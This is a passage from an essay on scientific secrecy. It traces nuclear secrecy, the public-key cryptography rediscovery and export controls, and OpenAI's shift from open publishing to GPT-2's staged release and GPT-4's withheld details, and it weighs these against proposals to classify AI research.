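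The graphite case shows that secrecy can leave a rival's error uncorrected as well as hide a discovery. But Szilard and Fermi could not have planned on a German mistake, because the Germans did their own experiment and could have got it right. The silence also hurt allies. British researchers followed French refugees in favouring heavy water, and Soviet physicists at first gave carbon little thought.

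Germany would probably have failed to build a bomb in any case. MIRI reports Grace's conclusion that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that it ended up far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, an article about a podcast interview with the historian Alex Wellerstein, reports his view that Germany and Japan did not think anyone could build a bomb during the war. A working graphite reactor might have made German officials more optimistic, but it would not have given them the huge factories that the American programme required. The best-supported claim is that withholding the figure delayed German reactor research.

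The lack of published papers also revealed the secrecy itself. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had helped make two years earlier, that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. He found none, and noticed that the well-known Western fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research. Flerov also could not learn the withheld results from the journals, and the graphite figure remained secret.

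Civilian scientists also introduced some of the strict rules that people later associated with the Army. In 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, a government body run mainly by scientists, decided that each person should see only the information needed for his own task. Quist explains that the committee's leaders wanted to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The Army applied the rule to the whole Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. The rule delayed the work at least once and allegedly contributed to a near-accident with uranium at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee.

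Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and Stalin knew about it before Harry Truman, who learned of it only on becoming president in 1945. Secrecy did protect the project from Congress, which was supposed to supervise it. Wellerstein points out that the project's managers worried most about Congress, which could have cut off their money.

### The Smyth report and the Pennsylvania seminars

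On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a technical history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it while the work was still secret. Bernstein says Groves wanted to account for the vast sums he had spent. According to Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012), the report was also meant to satisfy journalists and physicists and to show the project's scientists what they could now safely discuss.

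Smyth's report described the enormous industrial effort behind the bomb in some detail. It barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium and left out implosion, the method used to set off the Nagasaki bomb. Bernstein thinks the report mainly revealed how hard it was to produce the materials.

That autumn nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out what Smyth had omitted. They had spent the war on radar, had no access to nuclear secrets, and were not experts on the topics they chose. They used the Smyth report and prewar papers to give one another seminars on fission, reactors and the bomb, then compiled their notes into a book. They wanted to show that secrecy was futile, as many Manhattan Project scientists were publicly arguing. One chapter described implosion in simplified form.

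The publisher's reviewers thought parts of the book might be secret, so the scientists sent it to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, advised the government to make no comment, because asking for a specific deletion would reveal which guess was correct. An official from the project nevertheless accused the scientists of having seen secret reports, because they knew the word "implosion". They answered that it was in the dictionary.

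Groves insisted that they remove the section on bomb design, and they agreed. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) then held up the book until late 1948, partly because it wanted to collect 30 or 40 early copies whose recipients the publisher could no longer identify. By the time the book appeared, it was out of date and hardly anyone noticed it.

The episode is a less clean test of independent rediscovery than the scientists believed. A naval officer who had worked at Los Alamos suspected that they had tried out their guesses on former project members and watched their reactions. But although the deletion kept the book's readers from seeing implosion, it didn't keep the method from the Soviet Union, which showed its mastery of it before the United States declassified it in 1951.

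### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced the first draft of a law to replace wartime secrecy. It would have left basic research free and restricted only related technical information, but legislators found it difficult to draw that line. News of Soviet espionage in Canada and the United States then strengthened the case for tight control, and the Act that Truman signed on 1 August 1946 restricted both kinds of information.

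The Act created a category called Restricted Data: all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such information was secret unless the AEC declassified it, even if no official had judged it dangerous. The Act did not specify whether it covered discoveries by people outside government, but many thought it did. If so, a scientist who made such a discovery at home had no legal right to keep the notes. The most serious violations carried the death penalty.

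The Act controlled more than information. It made the AEC the owner of all fissionable material in the United States and, with minor exceptions for research, of the plants that produced it. It banned new patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and cancelled existing ones with compensation. For other inventions that used fissionable material or atomic energy, the AEC could require the patent owner to license them at a reasonable royalty.

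Together, these provisions left companies with little to gain from discovering a nuclear secret. A patent requires publication, which the secrecy rules forbade, and a private patent on bomb material would have been useless because only the state could legally own the material.

### The 1954 opening and the *Progressive* case

Private industry could not build nuclear power stations without access to the technology. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress let companies own and run reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel until 1964. The Act also restored patents on inventions for civilian use. The definition of Restricted Data hardly changed, but the AEC could now declassify information if publication posed no "undue risk", whereas the 1946 Act had allowed this only if publication would not adversely affect national security. In 1955 the AEC began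 to issue permits that gave companies access to secret data for civilian purposes.

The United States also began to share reactor technology with friendly countries. In 1946 Congress had assumed that helping another country build reactors would help it build bombs. By 1954 Congress accepted that risk and relied on safeguards to stop countries from diverting material to weapons.

The AEC could still stop private work. In 1950 it had made *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies ended their research on centrifuges for enriching uranium at the AEC's request. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. An official recalled at least one other such case, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter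 on government secrecy.

Nobody tested the law in court until 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret" by Howard Morland. Morland had pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. The government argued that he had combined known ideas in a way that nobody had published before, and that the combination was Restricted Data. A federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, temporarily barred the magazine from printing the article.

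The ban lasted about six months. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper published essentially the same information, and the government dropped the lawsuit. Morland's article appeared in November. Wellerstein reports that the appeal judges had doubted that anyone could make readily available material secret, and he thinks the case exposed the weak legal basis of Restricted Data. But the appeal court never ruled, so the statute still stands.

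### Proposals to classify AI research

The nuclear precedent is now common in debates about AI. In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of frontier models to digital nuclear weapons, according to *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that draws on AFP.

Scholars disagree about the lessons of nuclear secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI. Grace judged that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success. The philosopher Toby Ord emphasises Soviet spying, and argues that key AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time for safety research. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can damage decision-making inside organisations and the trust that cooperation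 requires.

Some researchers nevertheless want controls on publication. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe how Congress could let agencies classify sensitive AI research, including work done outside government, and call this a sound policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that restricts some research. It suggests that countries start by restricting the publication and funding of that research, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Under a proposal in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), high-risk organisations would submit their results to an authority before publishing them. This resembles Breit's committee, but taking part would be compulsory.

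In the United States, the First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that stops someone from publishing, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher explain that to ban a publication, the government would have to prove that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case about a leaked history of the Vietnam War. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to what nuclear weapons had already done. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that predictions about future AI would persuade a court in the same way.

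Mark and Scher also think, partly on the basis of court rulings on encryption software, that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. People write algorithms for other people to read and discuss, whereas weights are instructions to a machine. If they are right, the government could restrict the release of a finished model more easily than a paper on how to train one. Yet the paper might be more useful to a well-funded rival. Mark and Scher see fewer constitutional obstacles to a licensing system for models, as long as it has clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court.

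Zhang and Henderson argue that existing law might already cover open-weight models that contain nuclear secrets. If a company keeps the weights and can reliably block answers that reveal such secrets, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. But Zhang and Henderson also question whether controls on information make sense once many people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments may do better to intervene at later stages.

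The ATOMIC Act, a bill before Congress, takes a narrower approach than classifying AI research. It would have Department of Energy laboratories test the largest developers' models for nuclear risks, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include a model's generation of Restricted Data, so it would protect secrets that the law already covers. It is also meant to protect developers' trade secrets.

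### Scarce uranium, copyable models

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, only nine states have them, and no terrorist group is known to have one. Supporters of classification can cite this record, and Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have contributed to it indirectly. But Bernstein argues that the information needed to build a bomb has long been in circulation, and that fissile material is much harder to get. Wellerstein also doubts that secrecy did much more than slow the spread of weapons a little. A state that learns how a bomb works still has to mine uranium and either enrich it or build reactors to make plutonium, which requires large plants that other states can detect and sometimes inspect.

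AI has no equally effective barrier. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and run them on computers that have many other uses. Training a frontier model from scratch still takes large numbers of advanced chips, the closest counterpart to fissile material. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that more efficient training methods could reduce the number of chips required and make secret projects easier to hide. A leaked method can therefore also weaken controls on hardware.

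Knowledge can also make fissile material easier to produce, so the contrast with nuclear technology is only partial. Soviet forces captured the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe at the end of the Second World War and set him to work on centrifuges, about which he knew nothing. He designed one that was orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier models. After his release in 1956 he took his knowledge to the West, and Iran's centrifuges are modified versions of his design. But a country with the design must still build and run thousands of precise machines.

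Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic close access to two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Antipov reports that the government soon let some American partners use Mythos 5 again, and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Such an order can work while a company keeps the weights on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others already have.

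Secrecy about AI may thus be more valuable than nuclear secrecy, because fewer physical barriers remain if a method leaks. It may also be harder to maintain, because many private companies develop AI and their employees can carry methods from one to another. By contrast, Breit could censor a whole field by writing to a few journal editors. An AI regulator would also have to decide which results are dangerous in a technology with thousands of ordinary uses. McMahon's attempt in 1945 to separate basic nuclear science from its applications failed because of the same problem. In October 2026 the US government had still not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions* that this left it unclear even which models the framework covered.

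## Public-key cryptography: secret discovery, public rediscovery and failed controls

Governments that wanted to control nuclear weapons could restrict uranium as well as information, but cryptography requires no comparable raw material. A mathematician can invent a cipher with pencil and paper, and anyone with a computer can run it. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American academics soon discovered it independently and published it. The US government then tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through secrecy orders, voluntary review and export controls, but had largely given up by 2000.

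### How a public key works

With a traditional cipher, the sender and the recipient need the same secret key, so someone has to deliver it. In the 1970s banks sent keys by courier in padlocked briefcases, and the US government moved tons of them every day, according to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. Singh compares the public-key solution to a recipient who hands out open padlocks and keeps the only key. Anyone can lock a message in a box with one of these padlocks, but only the recipient can open it.

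The mathematical padlock relies on a task that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding the primes from their product is very hard. In the RSA system, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, an example with tiny primes works like this:

1. The recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get 33.
2. She publishes 33 and a second number, 3, which together form her public key.
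3. She computes (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and finds a private number, 7, such that 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20.
4. To send her the message 5, the sender computes 5³ = 125, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 26.
5. She computes 26⁷ = 8,031,810,176, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 5, which is the message.

An eavesdropper who sees 33, 3 and 26 could find the private number by splitting 33 into its primes. This is quick for 33, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do it in a reasonable time when the product has more than 600 digits.

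The recipient can also use her private number to sign a message. For the message 5, she computes 5⁷ and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 14. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 14 and dividing by 33, which leaves 5 again and shows that the signer knew the private number.

### The British discovery

In the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to manage their growing stocks of encryption keys. James Ellis worked on the problem at CESG, the code-making branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Like everyone else, he assumed that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret. A 1944 Bell Labs report changed his mind, according to his 1987 account, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. The report proposed that the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only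 the noisy signal, even though the callers had agreed on nothing in advance. Ellis realised that this worked because the recipient took part in the encryption.

He then proved that ordinary ciphers could work in a similar way, with the two sides looking up numbers in public tables too vast for anyone to search backwards. Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, illustrated this with a table of 2¹⁰⁰ entries, a 31-digit number. Nobody could build such a table, so Ellis had shown that the idea was possible without giving a usable method. He reported his proof inside CESG in January 1970, and mathematicians and engineers there spent almost four years looking for a practical version without finding one.

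Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined from Cambridge, found one in less than an hour. His *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November 1973, describes a special case of what became RSA. He estimated that factorising N, the product of two primes, would take an interceptor roughly N^(1/4) steps, or about 10²⁵ for a 100-digit number. Mathematicians have since found faster methods, which is one reason users now need much longer numbers.

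Malcolm Williamson, another young Cambridge graduate at GCHQ, proposed a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974) and thought of a simpler one later that year. In the simpler method, two people start from the same public number. Each raises it to a secret power, divides by a second public number and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power, divides by the second public number again and keeps the remainder. Both get the same result, which they can use as a key, and an eavesdropper cannot feasibly work it out.

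Williamson did not write this up until August 1976. He explained in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove the method was secure. He also lacked the background to follow the relevant published mathematics. Campbell points out in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that an academic in Williamson's position could have asked the best mathematicians in the world.

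GCHQ also had practical reasons to hesitate. Williamson estimated that agreeing on 1,600 bits of key would take a minicomputer about five minutes, and Cocks recalls that the hardware of the 1970s was inadequate. The agency worried about authentication too, since an enemy could send a public key and pretend to be someone else.

### How long the secret held

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. When Ellis saw their first paper, he commented that they had reached the point where he had started in 1969, but he also learned from it a solution to the authentication problem. In November 1976 they published the method of agreeing on a key that Williamson had found. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described RSA in a technical memo dated 4 April 1977.

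| Result | Secret discovery | Publication | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | about 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | about 3 years 4 months |
| Key agreement | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | about 2 years |

GCHQ kept its own work secret for much longer. It planned to reveal the work in 1987, but then the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright published his memoir *Spycatcher*, which embarrassed the government and made it more cautious. In December 1997, nearly 28 years after Ellis's report and the month after he died, GCHQ put the papers on the internet and Cocks described the work in a public lecture.

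Some historians were unhappy that GCHQ had released retyped copies instead of the originals, but Diffie accepted the British claim. In 2016, GCHQ's director published facsimiles of two papers Ellis wrote in 1970.

Ellis defended secrecy on the general ground that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* gives a more specific motive, that the agency wanted to hide how closely it worked with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The secrecy may have kept the method from foreign governments for a few years, but it protected no British system, because GCHQ had not put the method to use.

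Campbell thinks the silence made the world less safe. A leading American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties first learned of public-key methods from *Scientific American* and immediately started work on them. By 1986 sealed instruments around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan were using RSA. Publication in 1973 could have brought this work forward by at most about three and a half years, and slow computers might have cancelled much of that gain. The stronger evidence against secrecy is that outsiders did more with the idea. Diffie and Hellman solved a problem that had held GCHQ back, and companies were selling products by about 1985. "You people made much more of it than we did," Ellis told Diffie, according to Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019).

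GCHQ has since become more willing to publish. Cocks devised a new type of public-key scheme in 1998, and it appeared in print three years later. Hannigan (2016), then GCHQ's director, released Ellis's papers in a speech titled *Front doors and strong locks*. He admitted that the agency had not been "instinctively keen to share" with academics, and added that it had recently published a failed design for a cipher meant to resist quantum computers so that others could learn from the mistake.

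### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had seen no secret material, but still regarded their technique as classified. In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing and exporting articles on encryption might break the laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. Reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

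Hellman and two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present new work at a conference in October. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, advised that publication was legal. The executive order on classification did not cover independent research, and the Atomic Energy Act did not cover ciphers. The arms export law might apply, but a prosecution under it could fail on free-speech grounds. Schwartz warned Hellman that Stanford could not go to jail in his place if a court convicted him. Hellman gave the talks himself because a tenured professor could survive a long court case more easily than a student, but nobody was prosecuted.

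In 1978 the US government used the Invention Secrecy Act against two patent applications. One came from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, whose research the government's own National Science Foundation had funded. The other came from Carl Nicolai and his partners and covered a device that scrambled speech.

According to the NSA's internal history, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency was divided over Nicolai's device. Its eavesdropping staff wanted a secrecy order. Its research and code-making staff opposed it, and one of them argued that too many similar systems were already public. The director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security".

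The government withdrew both orders within months, after protests. An inventor could formally ask officials to cancel an order, usually by showing that the material was already public. Bremer (1978) wrote in a letter about the Wisconsin order that the university had not used this procedure and that its administrators had apparently got the order lifted through their contacts. Inventors without such contacts or press attention were in a weaker position. A later report by the U.S. Congress found that between 4,100 and 5,100 secrecy orders had been in force at any time over the previous two decades. A Korean War emergency provision had exempted many of them from periodic review until 1979.

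### Inman's case for restraint

Inman had visited Stanford and Berkeley to find out why academics cared about ciphers. They told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them. He accepted this but still worried that foreign governments would adopt the published methods and the NSA would no longer be able to read their messages. In 1979 he argued publicly that unrestrained discussion would also make it harder to protect the US government's own secrets.

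He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted new restrictions. The NSA then turned to voluntary restraint. At its request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group of academics and officials. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

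The scheme resembled Gregory Breit's 1940 review of fission papers, but it lacked the support of a war or a widely shared fear of the technology. It lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it fell apart because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, including the one for the grant that paid for Rivest's work on RSA. According to the NSA's own history, the proposal was too general for the reviewers to notice the threat. By the time anyone noticed, 7,000 people had written to MIT for a copy of the RSA memo.

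Inman later said the damage was smaller than he had feared, because for years few people outside government used strong encryption. Outsiders cannot check this, because only the NSA knows how much foreign traffic it could no longer read. After spies stole design data for the F-35 fighter jet, Inman also said he should have asked how quickly good encryption could reach companies.

### The end of the export controls

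Export controls restricted strong encryption for longer than the secrecy orders or voluntary review did. American law classed encryption software as a weapon, and in the early 1990s companies could not easily export mass-market programs with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student found such a key in eight days, using idle time on his institution's computers.

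The controls worked badly against software that people gave away. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the code as a book, which people overseas could legally buy and scan.

Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes how Microsoft and other companies lobbied against the rules so they could sell their best security products overseas, while the NSA and the FBI argued for limits. The government moved most encryption from the weapons list to ordinary trade controls in 1996. In 1999 an appeals court found that the licensing rules for source code violated the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's freedom of speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.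 By then even the NSA supported looser rules, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

In January 2000 new regulations let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review. The earlier controls had kept encryption weak in many ordinary products sold abroad for about a decade, but they did not stop foreign governments or determined individuals from obtaining strong encryption.

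### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. In modern terms, a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Users can change a stolen key in minutes, but they may have to replace every machine that uses a stolen design.

The principle is a rule for designers and does not require them to publish everything. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on concealment, because it creates false confidence and keeps out people who might find the flaws.

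Public scrutiny exposed flaws in other early public-key systems. Merkle and Hellman published one in 1978 that GCHQ had not anticipated, and Shamir broke it in 1982. Experts can also overlook a weakness in an openly published scheme for years. For example, an AI model weakened the signature scheme HAWK in 2026 by extending well-known tools, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*.

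IBM designed the **Data Encryption Standard (DES)**, a cipher, with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977 for banks and other civilian users. The design was public, but IBM and the NSA kept secret how they had chosen its substitution tables, which scramble the data. Many researchers suspected a back door.

Around 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how a cipher scrambles pairs of slightly different messages. It worked well against several ciphers but surprisingly badly against DES. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained that IBM had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. IBM kept quiet after talks with the NSA, because the attack was powerful against other ciphers. The secret held for about 16 years, far longer than GCHQ's. During that time, designers elsewhere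 who did not know of the attack built ciphers vulnerable to it, such as Japan's FEAL.

DES itself passed Kerckhoffs's test, since it withstood the attack in practice even after everyone knew about it. Its real weakness was its key length, which was public knowledge. The NSA had wanted a 48-bit key and IBM a 64-bit one, and they settled on 56 bits. That gave about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 256 times fewer than a 64-bit key would have allowed. Diffie and Hellman complained at the time that 56 bits was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a key in less than three days. The journalist Steven Levy reports that the machine cost a little over $200,000. He also thinks that nobody found a back door in DES because there was none.

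In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA had designed it around a secret cipher called Skipjack. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could listen in. Each call began with a block of data that identified the chip and let police recover the key for that call. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check.

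The government let five outside cryptographers examine Skipjack in confidence, and they found no serious weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Labs who later published the master-key flaw described earlier, tested a device that used the same system. The device checked the block of data that gave police access, but the check was only 16 bits long, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. By trying blocks automatically, Blaze could find a false one that passed in under an hour on average. A user could then use the NSA's strong encryption without the police being able to decrypt the messages.

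Blaze did this without knowing how Skipjack worked. The confidential reviewers had reported on the cipher, but the flaw was in the system around it. After the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, researchers broke slightly shortened versions but found no practical attack on the full cipher. The secrecy had therefore not hidden a bad cipher, but it had added to public distrust of Clipper, which few people bought.

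### Can the principle apply to AI?

Hall and colleagues argue that AI developers should learn from this history and state precisely which threats a system does not protect against, as security engineers do. They also want outside researchers to be free to look for flaws, which many AI products' terms of service forbid or discourage. They add that people cannot avoid technologies such as banking software or automated decisions about welfare, and depend on experts to judge them because they cannot do so themselves.

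Companies object that disclosure would expose trade secrets and weaken the incentive to innovate. Hall and colleagues reply that the security industry raised the same objection, and greater openness has not crippled it. Another objection is that criminals would misuse published AI systems. Hall and colleagues answer that criminals also use encrypted messaging, yet security researchers still support it because it protects dissidents and journalists. They accept that this judgement depends on context, and that fears of AI threatening human existence have no counterpart in computer security.

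The second reply is weaker than the first, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a capable AI model could help its user attack others. Shevlane and Dafoe add that even a good detector of AI-generated text or speech may provide little defence. When the developers of Grover filtered its fake news with their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Screening telephone calls for fake voices could require mass surveillance.

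Disclosure is also harder to repair with AI models than with software or cryptography. A software company can send out a patch, and a bank can replace its keys, although an eavesdropper who recorded old messages can still read them after breaking the cipher. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. If a model's weights are secret and someone steals them, they keep working after the company has trained a new model, whereas a stolen key becomes useless to the thief once the company replaces it.

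Kerckhoffs's principle applies better to the safeguards around a model that runs on its developer's own servers. A filter against dangerous requests has the weakness Kerckhoffs warned about if it fails once attackers learn how it works. Outsiders can test such a filter without the weights, much as Blaze tested Clipper without seeing its cipher, and the developer can fix the flaws they find for every user at once.

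According to Hall and colleagues, AI also raises problems that ordinary security work does not. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may include private information, so developers cannot always publish everything an outsider would need to judge the system. If a model leaks such data, it is unclear whether whoever discovers the leak should warn the developer, the owner of the data or the people it describes. Publishing the measures a developer uses to train or judge a model can also make them easier to game. Hall and colleagues cite the AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison than computer security, because flaws in both biology and AI are hard to fix. That comparison would give governments a larger role in deciding what to disclose.

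## GPT-2 to GPT-4: how OpenAI stopped publishing its methods

OpenAI became less open over time, whereas cryptography had become more open between the 1970s and 2000. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to publish its research. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months, citing the risk of misuse. In March 2023 it began selling access to GPT-4, a far more capable model, but kept the model's size, training data and training method secret, citing both safety and competition.

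### The founding promise and the 2016 email

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested the project that became OpenAI to Elon Musk in May 2015. Altman thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and wanted someone other than Google to do it first. In an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The original Manhattan Project had kept much of its work secret, which made it an odd model for an open laboratory.

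When OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later, in an email that UPI (2024) dates to 2 January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk and the other founders that he expected the laboratory to have good reason to "start being less open" as its work advanced. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

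Sutskever was responding to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities. If such a leap is possible, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough computers build an unsafe one. Sutskever therefore argued for future secrecy on safety grounds, but according to VentureBeat, he wrote in the email that sharing everything was the right short-term strategy "for recruitment purposes". Many leading AI researchers wanted to publish, and a new laboratory had to compete with Google for them.

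OpenAI (2024) released the email after Musk sued the company, to show that he had never thought its mission required giving away its most advanced technology. The email supports that claim, but it also shows that the founders privately expected to become less open than their announcement suggested, at a time when they were recruiting staff and raising money. Donors other than Musk eventually gave the non-profit more than $90 million. OpenAI told the public in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

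### GPT-2 in four stages

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and can then write text of its own. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, with a paper that described the model's design and performance. It released the weights of only the smallest version, and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the fear was that someone might use the model to mass-produce text that looked human, such as fake product reviews, comments and news.

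OpenAI then released the larger versions one at a time:

| Version | Number of weights | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | February 2019 |
| Medium | 355 million | May 2019 |
| Large | 774 million | August 2019 |
| Full | about 1.5 billion | November 2019 |

This was a staged release, in which a developer publishes successively larger or more capable versions and studies the effects between steps. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, explains that the intervals gave researchers time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Before OpenAI released the full model to the public, four institutions studied it under a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use.

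At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In one group, 72 percent judged the articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of GPT-2's better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August and wrote in the announcement that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

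A later Cornell survey asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The medium model scored 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the full one 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase of 0.19 points as a reason for releasing the full model. This reasoning has a weakness, because it compares each version only with the one before. The full model scored 0.84 points above the medium one, but by November the large model was already public and had become the baseline. A developer who judges every step this way could release something dangerous through a series of small increases.

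Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They trained versions of it on four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. A group at the University of Oregon looked for biases in the model's output, and another at the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could recognise its text.

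OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered this too low for use on its own. It had estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. To see why, suppose that a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and that a detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 machine posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote, which is about five in six of all flagged posts. A detector with 99.9 percent accuracy would catch 9,990 machine posts and wrongly flag 990 others.

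### The replication by two students

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several other developers followed OpenAI's example and limited their own releases. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release a large model, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator.

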